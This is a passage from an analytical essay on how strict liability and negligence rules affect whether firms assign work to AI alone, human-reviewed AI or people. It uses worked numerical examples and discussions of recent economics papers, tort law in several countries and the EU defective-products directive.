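Finally, courts may judge the mode correctly, so that due care means using the mode with the lowest total cost, including the harm. The practice then chooses that mode to avoid liability, and the thresholds are the same as under strict liability.

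| Rule | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Below $3,600 | $3,600 to $13,333 | Above $13,333 |
| Negligence, courts never fault the mode | Always | Never | Never |
| Negligence, unreviewed AI is careless | Below $1,800 | Above $1,800 | Never |
| Negligence, only the engineer is careful | Below $3,600 | $3,600 to $8,000 | Above $8,000 |
| Negligence, courts judge the mode correctly | Below $3,600 | $3,600 to $13,333 | Above $13,333 |

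Replacing negligence with strict liability can therefore add people to the work, remove them or change nothing, depending on what courts required under negligence. If courts had ignored the choice of mode, strict liability would bring reviewers and engineers back to the more harmful jobs. If courts had required review for every job, it would remove reviewers from jobs with harm between $1,800 and $3,600.

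If courts judge the mode of work correctly and the AI improves enough, due care can come to require using it. With an AI error rate of 0.1% and harm of $10,000, the total cost is $12 for AI alone, $25 for reviewed AI and $80 for the engineer, so a firm that insisted on engineers would be negligent when they made mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that professional standards already move towards new tools in this way, although they still place the duty on a person, who can supervise only a limited amount of work.

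Even when the thresholds are the same, strict liability and negligence lead to different volumes of work, as Shavell's analysis of activity levels implies. On a job with $10,000 of harm, reviewed AI costs the practice $70 under strict liability and $20 under negligence. If competition keeps prices equal to costs, a builder who values a calculation at $40 will buy it only under negligence, at a net loss to society of $30. Practices may therefore employ more reviewers under negligence than under strict liability, since each job needs the same review and they take on more jobs.

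### The human-AI substitution principle

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a similar condition for organisations in general. An AI replaces a person when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR,

where C′ and C are the costs of the AI and the person, R′ and R are their risks, and λ is the weight the organisation gives to risk. The AI's risk combines unreliability, legal and regulatory exposure, and damage to reputation. Even if the AI is cheaper to run, the organisation keeps the person when the difference in risk is large enough. Banerjee and Singh call this the "buffer region".

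The beam example fits this condition if risk means expected liability and λ is 1. The AI then replaces the engineer when 2 + 0.01H is less than 60 + 0.002H, which is true when H is below $7,250. The buffer region is everything above that threshold. If the practice gave risk twice the weight (λ = 2), the region would start at $3,625.

But Banerjee and Singh compare only the person and the AI, and don't consider having one review the other's work. Between $3,600 and $7,250, their condition gives the job to the AI alone, although a review would pay for itself. Between $7,250 and $13,333, it keeps an engineer on the whole calculation, although the practice could do better with the AI and a reviewer. Much of the apparent protection for the engineer's job may therefore only preserve a smaller job reviewing the AI's work.

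Banerjee and Singh's numerical example also shows how easily the buffer region can disappear. In a professional services firm, a junior analyst costs $101,500 a year, including $7,500 for risk, while the AI costs $40,950, including $30,000 for risk. The AI remains cheaper even when they raise its legal and regulatory exposure to a level they consider typical of healthcare or defence. By the same arithmetic, the AI's risk cost would have to be about three times its original level before the analyst became the cheaper option. They take wages and running costs from published evidence, but they assume the risk figures, which determine whether the buffer region exists.

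Banerjee and Singh suggest that AI carries more risk partly because nobody can punish it or hold it legally liable. That argument is weak where the firm is strictly liable whichever mode of work it uses. It would hold only if a rule treated AI and people differently, or if customers forgave people more readily than machines.

They acknowledge that the abrupt switch in their model depends on costs that rise in proportion to the amount of work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case where costs don't. When an AI agent acts on the results of its own earlier actions, an unreviewed error can spread to later steps. Expected harm then rises faster as the share of unreviewed actions grows, so reviewing only some of them can be best. In one of the paper's examples, the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review, and the firm should still review about a fifth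 of the actions.

Liability is not the only reason a firm might automate only part of a job. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), more accurate AI costs more, and a firm may stop at an AI that does part of the work because the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. A firm that keeps people on a task may therefore be limiting its spending on AI rather than its liability.

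### Dividing cases between the AI and the human

The beam model assigns every job with the same harm to the same mode, but a screening clinic can do better by sorting its scans. *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) compares radiologists alone, AI alone, and a "delegation" strategy in which the AI clears the scans it rates as low risk and sends the rest to a radiologist. Delegation resembles the use for which Vara obtained its certificate. Using data from a contest between mammography algorithms, Ahsen and colleagues estimate that delegation would cost 17.5% to 30.1% less than radiologists alone.

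The model includes two kinds of error. After a false alarm, the clinic pays for a follow-up examination. After a missed cancer, it faces an expected litigation cost, which accounts for the chance that the patient sues and the chance that she wins. Strict liability would probably increase that cost, because the patient would no longer have to prove carelessness.

A clinic can respond to a higher litigation cost by making the AI more cautious, without bringing back a radiologist. It does this by lowering the level of suspicion at which the AI stops clearing a scan. Under delegation, more scans then go to the radiologist. Under AI alone, more healthy women go directly to follow-up examinations without a radiologist reading their scans.

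The cheapest mode depends on how common the disease is, how accurate the radiologists are and how well the algorithm separates healthy patients from sick ones. If the radiologists perform well, the clinic moves from radiologists alone to delegation and then to AI alone as the algorithm improves. If the radiologists are less accurate and the disease's prevalence is low compared with the ratio of follow-up to litigation costs, delegation is never the cheapest mode, and the clinic switches directly from radiologists to AI.

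## Whether adoption jumps or rises gradually

A firm that uses the cheapest mode for one kind of job will switch abruptly at a threshold. Gao and Huang argue much more broadly that strict liability divides the whole labour market into steps, with AI taking over most of the work where mistakes cost little, but not much of the work where they lead to lawsuits or deaths. Adoption can jump for several reasons, but strict liability is a less likely one than they suggest.

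### Gao and Huang's index

Gao and Huang use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to break 923 occupations down into 2,087 work activities, such as examining a crime scene for evidence. Four language models scored each activity for feasibility (how easily AI could do it without a person) and risk (how bad a failure would be).

| Score | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complex physical work, delicate emotional support, or final moral and legal decisions | |
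| 1 | AI needs custom links to older systems or hardware | Typos that are easy to fix |
| 2 | AI needs tools such as web search | A wrong internal email |
| 3 | A language model can do it unaided | Loss of a client |
| 4 | | Legal action, a severe reputation crisis or a major safety incident |
| 5 | | Danger to life, loss of a licence or bankruptcy |

Gao and Huang averaged the models' scores, rounded them to whole numbers and converted each pair into an automation index:

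| | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feasibility 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feasibility 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Feasibility 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They define the index as the probability that AI will do the activity with no human involvement within one to three years, but say it should be used only as a relative measure. At risk 4, the index never exceeds 0.3, which they interpret as AI assisting a person who reviews the work and is responsible for it. At risk 5, it is always zero.

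A task usually consists of several activities, and its score is the lowest score among them. If four activities score 1.0 and the fifth scores zero, the task scores zero rather than the average of 0.8, because a person is still needed for the fifth. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

On this measure, 41 occupations (4.4%) are highly exposed, with scores of at least 0.6. Another 408 (44.2%) score between 0.3 and 0.6, and 474 (51.4%) score below 0.3. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, followed by editors and mathematicians. Oral surgeons are among those that score zero.

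The legal argument for separate regimes is only a few sentences long and rests on the premise that the law in high-risk settings will "often enforce Strict Liability", which in this index means at risk 4 and above.

### Where the steps come from

The steps in the index come from the conversion table, which Gao and Huang wrote themselves. They call 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 heuristic values and invite others to recalibrate them with insurance and settlement data. They present the values as approximations to the point where a firm's gain from more automation equals the added expected liability. That point often moves gradually, though, rather than in steps.

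Suppose the engineering practice saves $58 on each calculation that the AI does alone instead of an engineer. For simplicity, the engineer makes no errors. The AI's error rate rises steadily from zero on the plainest beams to 2% on the most unusual ones. A strictly liable practice automates the plain beams first and stops when the expected liability on the next one reaches $58.

| Harm from an error | Share of calculations the AI does alone |
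|---|---|
| $2,900 | 100% |
| $5,800 | 50% |
| $11,600 | 25% |
| $29,000 | 10% |

Doubling the harm halves the share of calculations the practice automates, and the share changes gradually throughout. If the AI's error rate were 1% on every beam, the practice would automate all the calculations when the harm was below $5,800 and none when it was above. Strict liability applies in both cases, but adoption jumps only when the jobs are all alike.

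A wide gap between risk 3 and risk 4 means that AI should do much less of the work at risk 4, but it doesn't make adoption jump either. Harms come in every size between losing a client and losing a lawsuit, and any smooth relationship will look like a series of steps once someone sorts it into five categories.

The scores also cannot separate strict liability from other reasons for caution. A risk score of 4 covers "legal action", which could be a negligence claim or a strict liability claim, and it also covers damage to a firm's reputation. The instructions to the models don't specify which liability rule applies. Expected liability is the probability of failure multiplied by the damages, but the risk score leaves out the probability. If an AI killed one person in every ten million uses and the damages were €5 million, expected liability would be €0.50 a use, less than the cost of almost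 any human review, but the index would still be zero.

The best evidence for a real break at risk 4 comes from human judgments. Gao and Huang recruited 31 experts in the United States, China and South Korea, 11 from technology and 20 from fields such as law, ethics and management, to score a sample of 100 activities. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most, the average risk score was 2.51 from the models, 2.69 from the technology experts and 2.86 from the other experts. In interviews, managers said risks 1 to 3 differed in degree, but described litigation and death as a different kind of boundary. Firms run by such managers might well be more cautious than expected liability alone would make them.

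This evidence is limited, though. On the 49 activities where the models agreed, both groups of experts gave slightly lower risk scores than the models did (3.62 and 3.65, against 3.80). Managers may have described a boundary partly because the scale they used has one. Gao and Huang also left the experts' scores out of the index, because the conversion table already penalises high risk and they did not want to penalise it twice.

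The feasibility score reintroduces some double counting. An activity scores zero for feasibility if it involves a final legal decision, even if an AI could make the decision well. A judge's ruling could therefore score zero because of who must answer for it. The index would then show that legal responsibility keeps people in place, but only because the scoring instructions already include that assumption.

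At the other end of the labour market, scores of zero often have little to do with law. Dishwashers and floor sanders score zero, and janitors score 0.01. A broken plate seldom leads to a lawsuit, and the obvious obstacle is that a language model cannot handle physical objects. Gao and Huang cite this obstacle as Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception are easy for people but hard for machines. Physical difficulty and legal risk both lower an oral surgeon's score, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the score.

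To check how far the results depend on the conversion table, Gao and Huang tried two others. In the "aggressive" version, the most feasible activities score 1.0 at risk 3 and 0.7 at risk 4. In the "conservative" version, everything from risk 4 upwards scores zero. The ranking of occupations hardly changed: its rank correlations with the original were 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order.

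The order of occupations stays almost the same in the conservative version, which removes the regime in which a person reviews high-risk AI work, and in the aggressive version, which more than doubles the highest score available in that regime. This stability supports the ordering, at least for someone who accepts the underlying scores, but it makes the ranking nearly useless for telling which version is right. It also doesn't support the steps in the table, because values that fell smoothly with risk might well produce much the same order.

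The feasibility scores will date quickly. All four models were small ones from 2024 that could run on two graphics cards, and Gao and Huang expect the scores to need revision within six to twelve months. They also give two views of how long the protection will last. At one point they call human review a permanent, legally mandated feature of the labour market. Later they say the protection of high-risk work rests entirely on current AI's lack of causal reasoning, and would collapse if AI became reliable. The second view fits the expected-liability calculation better, since a strictly liable firm has less reason to pay for review as errors become rarer.

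### One job and many jobs

Even when a single job switches abruptly, the total can change gradually. In the engineering practice, beams with different harms switch at different AI error rates. If its jobs are spread evenly between no harm and $20,000 of harm, and its other costs and error rates are the same as before, the work divides as follows:

| AI's error rate | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Engineer alone |
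|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 16% | 75% |
| 1.5% | 12% | 24% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% | 49% | 33% |
| 0.75% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The practice as a whole moves gradually, even though each job switches to AI all at once. Differences between firms would make an industry move even more gradually.

Adoption can rise gradually as the error rate falls and still happen quickly. The engineer's share falls from three quarters to zero while the error rate falls from 2% to 0.75%. Many firms also use the same few AI models, so a new release can lower the error rate for all of them in the same week. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.5% overnight, the share handled by AI alone would double and the engineer would have no calculations left to do from scratch. The jump would come from the timing of the release, and it would be larger if most jobs carried about the same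 harm.

Gao and Huang's results have this pattern. An activity's exposure score can take only five values, but occupation scores range from 0 to 0.71, with many in between, because each one averages over several tasks. The three exposure groups come from cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.6.

### The cliff at due care

Under strict liability, a firm that takes slightly more care lowers its expected liability only slightly, but under negligence its expected liability drops abruptly to zero when it reaches due care. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) describes strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction.

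The effect appears when firms differ. Suppose three screening clinics send their most suspicious scans to a radiologist and let the AI report the rest alone. If a clinic reviews a share s of its scans, the expected harm is €40 × (1 − s)² per scan. A review costs €8 at the first clinic, €24 at the second and €40 at the third. Courts define due care as reviewing 70% of scans, which is the right share for the average clinic.

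| Cost of a review | Share reviewed under strict liability | Share reviewed under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| €8 | 90% | 70% |
| €24 | 70% | 70% |
| €40 | 50% | 70% |

Under strict liability, each clinic reviews the share of scans that suits its own costs, while under negligence all three review 70%. A clinic that reviewed 69% of its scans would have an expected liability of €3.84 a scan. Reviewing one more percentage point would remove that liability under negligence but reduce it only to €3.60 under strict liability.

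Now suppose courts come to accept 60% as due care. Under negligence, all three clinics cut their reviews to 60% at once. Under strict liability, none of them changes anything, because the harm and the cost of review are the same as before. So the rule more likely to make a whole industry hand work to AI in one go is negligence, the opposite of what Gao and Huang's argument would suggest. (An insurance policy that excludes unreviewed AI can create a similar cliff under either rule.)

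In practice, adoption may rise gradually rather than jump. Clinics don't know exactly what a court will require, and courts sometimes misjudge what a clinic did. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci show that such uncertainty leads firms to differ again in how much care they take. If the chance of being found negligent falls gradually as a clinic reviews more scans, its liability doesn't disappear at any single point, so clinics that can review scans more cheaply review more of them.

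They identify a second effect, which works through firms' beliefs. A clinic that knows courts expect "reasonable" review, but doesn't know how much that is, will judge partly by its own experience. If its reviews are cheap, it will tend to think that reviews are cheap for everyone and that courts will expect many. Clinics with expensive reviews will expect a laxer standard. These mistakes push each clinic towards the amount of review that suits it.

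Legal uncertainty also has drawbacks. Court errors can lead firms to take too much care, but firms can also take too little if they think the verdict is close to random. The published version of *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* finds that uncertainty worsens incentives for firms with mid-range costs and improves them for firms with very low or very high costs.

Courts have had little chance to decide how much human review of AI is enough, so firms that face negligence liability today are probably adopting AI gradually. As judgments and professional guidelines settle the question, firms might quickly converge on the same arrangement.

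Strict liability leads to gradual change only in the level of care, such as the share of scans a radiologist reviews. A clinic that must choose between having a radiologist and having none switches at a threshold under either rule.

### Jobs that fail as a whole

A different kind of jump arises when tasks depend on each other. The economist Michael Kremer modeled production in which one weak part ruins the whole. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986.

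*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time between several tasks, and output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much the firm gains from automating the next.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas and a co-author, sets out the model's equations, which are simple enough to try with small numbers. Suppose a worker has three hours for three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities, so spending one hour on each task gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.8.

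| Tasks automated | Worker's time per remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 hours | 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.80 |
| 2 | 3 hours | 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92 |
| 3 | | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 |

The machine is worse at every task than the worker was, but output still nearly doubles when it takes over two of the three. If it also took over the third, output would fall by almost three quarters, so the firm would automate that task only if the worker's wage exceeded the value of the lost output.

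If the machine costs nothing, automating the second task raises output only if the machine's quality is above 0.75. The firm therefore automates the whole task as quality rises from 0.74 to 0.76. Sometimes automation is profitable only if the firm automates two tasks together. For example, if the machine's quality is 1.3 and automating each task costs as much as two units of output are worth, automating one task adds 1.93 units and loses money. Automating two adds 4.07 units at a cost equal to 4 units, so the firm makes a profit. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls this kind of adoption "lumpy", because firms may buy a package of tools instead of automating one task after another.

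Imas and a co-author ask what a firm would gain by spending $10 million to automate one task in a job. The firm still needs the worker if the job has 19 other tasks that only people can do, but it saves the whole wage if this is the last task left. A job can therefore survive for years as its tasks are automated, then disappear when the last one is.

Liability could strongly affect whether adoption jumps or rises gradually, because the last task left to a person is often the one that carries the legal risk. Suppose an engineer costs a small practice $90,000 a year and AI does all her work except approving designs, which takes a tenth of her time. If AI approved them too, the practice's expected liability would rise by $50,000 a year. Her approvals take only $9,000 worth of time, so the practice would keep her for them if it could pay for that time alone. But if it can employ her only full-time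 and has no other work for her, it saves $40,000 a year by letting her go. If the added liability were $100,000, it would keep her. A large practice can instead give all the approvals to one engineer in ten and reduce its staff gradually.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) derive jumps in adoption from the order in which people do tasks. They consider a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. The AI could do the middle three steps, with the data scientist checking only the draft. They call such a run of AI steps a chain. Checking the draft takes the same effort however many of the earlier steps the AI did, so the only drawback of adding a step to the chain is that failure becomes somewhat more likely.

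A firm may give the AI a step that a person would do better, because bringing in a person would break the chain of AI steps and require another check. While the division of steps between people and AI stays the same, costs fall smoothly as the AI improves. But when the AI reaches certain levels of quality, a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and several steps can move to the AI at once.

In the version of the model where jobs and wages are fixed, firms minimise the time that work takes, so they lose time when a chain fails but pay no damages. Adding damages would shorten the chains. Suppose the AI works out the load on a beam and then the size of the beam, with a 1% chance of a harmful error at each step. The engineer can review each step, at $18 per review, and catch half the errors, or review only the final result for $18 and catch 40%, because errors in the first step are harder to see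 by then. Separate reviews let through an error in about 1.0% of jobs and a single review in about 1.2%. The second review is worth its cost only if an error does more than about $9,200 of harm. Strict liability would therefore lead firms to add a second review in the more dangerous jobs, even though the AI did the same steps in all of them.

Demirer and colleagues studied where AI is used by combining ratings of which tasks AI can do with data on what people use Anthropic's models for. They put the tasks in order using both practitioners' records of business processes and sequences generated by a language model. The steps that AI does are next to each other much more often than chance would predict. Similar steps are also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI also does the neighbouring steps. Firms use AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps are scattered. These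 patterns are what one would expect if chains matter, but the data cover a single point in time and do not show firms switching suddenly.

Gao and Huang also cite Kremer when they score each task by its lowest-scoring activity. In their index, though, one difficult activity always lowers the whole task's score, whereas in a chain, automating the easy steps can lead firms to automate a difficult one too. Using the minimum also fits poorly with their definition of the index as a probability. If five activities each had an independent 0.7 chance of full automation, the chance of automating all five would be only 0.17, but the task would score 0.7. The index then averages task scores to score an occupation, although Gans and Goldfarb warn that such linear averages overstate how many people AI will displace when tasks depend on each other.

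### A smooth model, and a jump without liability

Two other models from 2026 show how far the answer depends on what a modeller assumes about costs. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Vishal Srivastava and Tanmay Sah let the degree of automation, A, take any value between 0 and 1. The expected loss from a decision is

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],

which is the probability that the AI fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at that degree of automation, times the average severity of the harm. The firm adds this loss to the costs of automation and oversight and picks the A with the lowest total. When the loss rises faster and faster as A increases, the best A usually lies somewhere in the middle, and it slides down smoothly as harm becomes more severe. Nothing in the model would make a firm jump at the border between moderate and severe harm.

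The smoothness is an assumption, however. If costs and harm all changed in proportion to A, the best choice would generally be either full automation or none. The paper also measures A partly in steps. One of its three components, decision authority, is 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides, which is much the same as the three modes of work. A equals the largest of the three components, so it jumps to 1 when a firm stops requiring human approval, however quickly the firm could detect a failure or override the system.

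Srivastava and Sah illustrate the model with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after it installed faulty software. Knight lost its own money, so it already had the incentive that strict liability is meant to create. Using probabilities they assumed, Srivastava and Sah estimate that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million.

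In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, the rising cost of accuracy can make partial automation the cheapest choice. Wensu Li, Neil Thompson and their co-authors leave out liability and count only the labour that AI saves and what the AI costs. The firm in their model first decides whether to adopt AI at all, which means paying a fixed cost for engineers to build and maintain the system. It then chooses how accurate the system should be.

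The fixed cost can make adoption jump. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on a task, and automating a share r of it saves $100,000 × r in wages but costs $60,000 × r² for the necessary accuracy. The most profitable share is 83%, which leaves a gain of about $41,700 a year before the fixed cost. If the fixed cost is $42,000 a year, the firm automates nothing. If the fixed cost falls to $41,000, the firm automates 83% of the task.

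Li, Thompson and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. When each firm had to build its own system, only about 11% of the pay for those tasks went to work that was worth automating. When many firms shared a system and its fixed costs, that share rose sharply, and firms that adopted AI typically automated most of the task. An industry could therefore switch suddenly from no AI to mostly AI, with a few people left to handle the remainder, which is the pattern Gao and Huang predict, even if no firm in it had ever paid damages for a mistake.

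## Where the law imposes strict liability on risky work

Gao and Huang's argument also relies on the claim that the law often imposes strict liability where mistakes are dangerous. But most professionals aren't strictly liable. A surgeon, lawyer or auditor who takes due care usually owes nothing when something goes wrong. Strict liability is more common for dangerous materials, defective products and injuries to a firm's own workers. The rules also vary between countries. A careful driver who hits a cyclist usually has to pay in France, but not in the United States.

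| Work | The usual rule | Where liability is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Doctor or hospital pays for negligence | Makers of defective devices and drugs |
| Law | Lawyer or law firm pays for negligence | Rarely |
| Audit | Audit firm pays for negligence | The audited company, for errors in a US share offering |
| Structural engineering | Engineer or practice pays for negligence | France, for serious defects in a new building |
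| Driving | US: driver pays for negligence | France and Germany, when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist |
| Aviation | US: airline pays for negligent damage on the ground | Injured passengers on international flights, up to a limit |
| Hazardous industry | US: often negligence, as for petroleum and rail freight | Blasting; nuclear accidents in many countries |
| Injuries to employees | Employer pays, whoever was at fault | The usual rule, but with limited benefits |

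### Professional mistakes

A patient who sues a doctor must normally show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague, not just that the result was bad. New Zealand is an exception because, as Shavell notes, it abolished the right to sue for personal injury in 1974 and set up a general compensation scheme instead. Patients there can receive money without proving fault, but their doctors are not strictly liable. The money comes from the scheme rather than the clinic that made the mistake, so the clinic has little reason to prefer either a radiologist or an AI.

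Lawyers are also liable for negligence, and the client must usually show that a competent lawyer would have got a better result. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The fine was a court penalty, not damages, but a client who lost money over such a brief could easily prove carelessness. Lawyers therefore have good reason to check AI-generated citations even without strict liability.

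Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must compensate investors for important misstatements in its registration statement, the document that describes the offering, however careful the company was. Its auditor can escape liability for the same misstatement by showing that it investigated reasonably. A company that uses AI to prepare its accounts therefore faces a stricter rule than an auditor that uses AI to check them.

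Engineers, too, are generally liable only for negligence, but France is stricter. For ten years after a building is finished, the builders, architects and engineers whom the owner hired must pay for damage that threatens its solidity, unless they can prove an outside cause. A French practice whose beam fails can't defend itself by showing that it calculated carefully, so it is almost in the position of the strictly liable practice in the beam example, although the rule protects the building's owner and not a passer-by under the balcony.

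Vicarious liability adds one strict element to all of this work. If an employee negligently harms someone on the job, the employer pays even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. But someone must still have been negligent, so if a hospital's radiologist takes due care and still misses a tumour, neither she nor the hospital owes the patient anything. An AI is not an employee, so the rule doesn't obviously extend to its mistakes.

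So the professions that Gao and Huang score as most protected by legal risk mostly work under negligence rules. A clinic or law firm may still keep people on for fear of lawsuits, but that fear would come from uncertainty about what counts as due care rather than from a duty to pay for mistakes made despite it.

### Vehicles, aircraft and dangerous materials

In the United States, a driver who injures a pedestrian or cyclist pays only if negligent. Shavell reports that vehicle accidents there killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in 2015. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, drivers are usually liable for such injuries even without fault, provided the victim was not to blame. The leading French case, from 1930, involved a department store's delivery truck that hit a young girl. The court imposed liability even though nobody could show that the driver was negligent. French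 courts apply the same principle to most things under a person's control, including lifts and boards with protruding nails, and strict liability has become more important there than negligence.

German law is almost the reverse in structure. Its civil code is based on fault, and the legislature creates strict liability one activity at a time. A German court that wanted to make clinics strictly liable for AI would have to wait for a statute, whereas a French court could at least consider whether software counts as a "thing". (It might not, since the French principle concerns physical objects.)

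American courts usually apply negligence when an aircraft damages property on the ground, while British law makes the aircraft's owner strictly liable. Most countries follow the Montreal Convention for passengers on international flights. Under this treaty, the airline pays up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, whether or not it was careful. It can avoid paying damages above that limit by proving that it was not negligent.

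Strict liability fits hazardous industry most naturally, but even there it applies to only some activities. Blasting firms are strictly liable in the United States, and so are nuclear operators in countries that have joined the main international conventions. But American courts generally apply negligence to petroleum storage, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying chlorine.

Injuries to a firm's own workers are a much larger area of strict liability. Under workers' compensation in the United States, the employer or its insurer pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault, and in return the employee usually can't sue the employer. Here strict liability may speed up automation, because a factory that replaces the worker beside a press with a robot no longer has to pay for injuries to that worker.

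### The American test for dangerous activities

American courts normally make a careful party pay for harm from an activity only if the activity is not in common use and creates a "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Both requirements come from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow.

Courts have read "common" broadly. An activity can qualify because a large share of people do it, as with driving, or because it is present everywhere in a community, even if only one company does it, as with gas pipes. According to Shavell, courts have also classed running a dam, irrigating crops, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks as common. They have ruled both ways on pesticide spraying.

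Shavell's 2018 article argues that this second requirement is a mistake. Suppose a blasting firm would train its workers better if it had to pay for every accident. It would compare the cost of the training with the liability it would avoid, and that comparison doesn't depend on how many other firms do blasting. So if strict liability is worth having for one firm, it should be worth having for a thousand. Shavell adds that the requirement exempts the activities that cause the most harm in total. If keeping poisonous snakes is as dangerous to the neighbours as driving is to cyclists, society would do better to exempt the few snake owners than the millions of drivers.

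None of the other countries Shavell examined requires an activity to be uncommon for strict liability to apply. In a 1994 case about a tannery that polluted a city's water, the English law lords remarked that a practice could be common in the tanning industry and still attract strict liability. The tannery was not held liable because it could not have foreseen the pollution. Shavell finds that the advisers who wrote the first Restatement in 1938 invented the American requirement rather than taking it from earlier cases.

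He also responds to the worry that strict liability would discourage useful activities, mainly by arguing that a firm should do less of an activity if its benefits don't cover the harm. When an activity also benefits outsiders, he would add a subsidy. If a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefits to other people, the firm should pay a net $4,000, which is $5,000 in damages minus a $1,000 subsidy.

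But a court can't hand out subsidies. With strict liability alone, the blasting firm pays $1,000 too much, and with negligence it pays $4,000 too little, so strict liability comes closer to the right amount. If the outside benefits were $3,000, negligence would be closer. This matters for AI to the extent that early users help everyone else, for example by finding errors that the developer then fixes in every copy of the software. It also gives some reason to doubt Shavell's claim that numbers are irrelevant, because he assumes that each firm affects only its own potential victims. That assumption may not hold for firms that share one AI model.

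### What happens when AI becomes common

The first half of the American test rules out strict liability for much AI work. A bad contract or a false audit does no physical harm, and a court might not regard one missed tumour in 10,000 scans as a highly significant risk. Shavell also notes that the requirement of uncommon use doesn't apply to professional malpractice or defective products, which have their own rules. The test is therefore most relevant to AI that controls something dangerous near strangers.

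For that kind of AI, the test could make strict liability temporary. Suppose building firms start using AI-controlled drones to lift heavy materials over busy streets, instead of using crews with hoists. Even with due care, each flight causes $60 of expected harm to people below. Assume for simplicity that the crews harm nobody. The drones save a firm between $0 and $100 per flight, depending on the site, and firms are spread evenly across that range.

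While the drones are unusual, courts apply strict liability, and only the 40% of firms that save more than $60 adopt them. A court may eventually decide that drones over building sites have become common and apply negligence instead. Careful firms would then no longer pay the $60, giving the remaining 60% a reason to switch, so the end of strict liability would cause adoption to jump. Because these later firms save less than the harm they add, each of their flights would be a net loss to society.

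Much would depend on how a court described the activity. A firm's lawyer would prefer "using AI", which is already common, while the victim's lawyer would prefer "flying half a tonne of steel over a pavement with no pilot", which is not. The Restatement's definition of common use doesn't settle which description is right.

### Automated vehicles

Legislators have gone further with vehicles than with most other uses of AI. Under a 2018 British statute, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

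Germany kept its existing rule. The vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it and bears its costs, is strictly liable whether a person or a computer is driving. The statute limits the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident, or €10 million when an automated driving function caused the accident. Since 2021 German law has required driverless vehicles to have a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, so a haulage company could not drop the supervisor even if she never prevented an accident.

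The United States has no general federal rule on who pays when an automated vehicle injures someone. Victims rely on state law, which usually means suing the operator for negligence or the manufacturer for a defective product. Some states have settled the narrower question of who is responsible for traffic violations. Texas, for example, treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so the owner is responsible if the vehicle runs a red light. That rule alone doesn't make the owner pay an injured pedestrian without proof of fault.

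### The European rule for defective AI

The largest extension of strict liability to AI is the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. It explicitly covers software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old directive, but a substantial modification, including one caused by an AI system's continued learning, can bring a product under the new one.

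The directive removes the need to prove fault, but it does not make developers liable for every error. The victim must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, regardless of how carefully the developer worked.

Take the screening AI that wrongly clears one scan in 10,000, at a cost of €400,000 each time. If the developer paid for all of these errors, its expected liability would be €40 a scan. If courts found a defect behind only a quarter of them, it would be €10. If the developer passed this cost on to clinics only for scans that no radiologist reviews, a €15 review that prevents most of the errors would be worth buying at €40 a scan but not at €10. Patients would bear the harm from errors where courts found no defect, just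 as they do under negligence when a mistake is made despite reasonable care.

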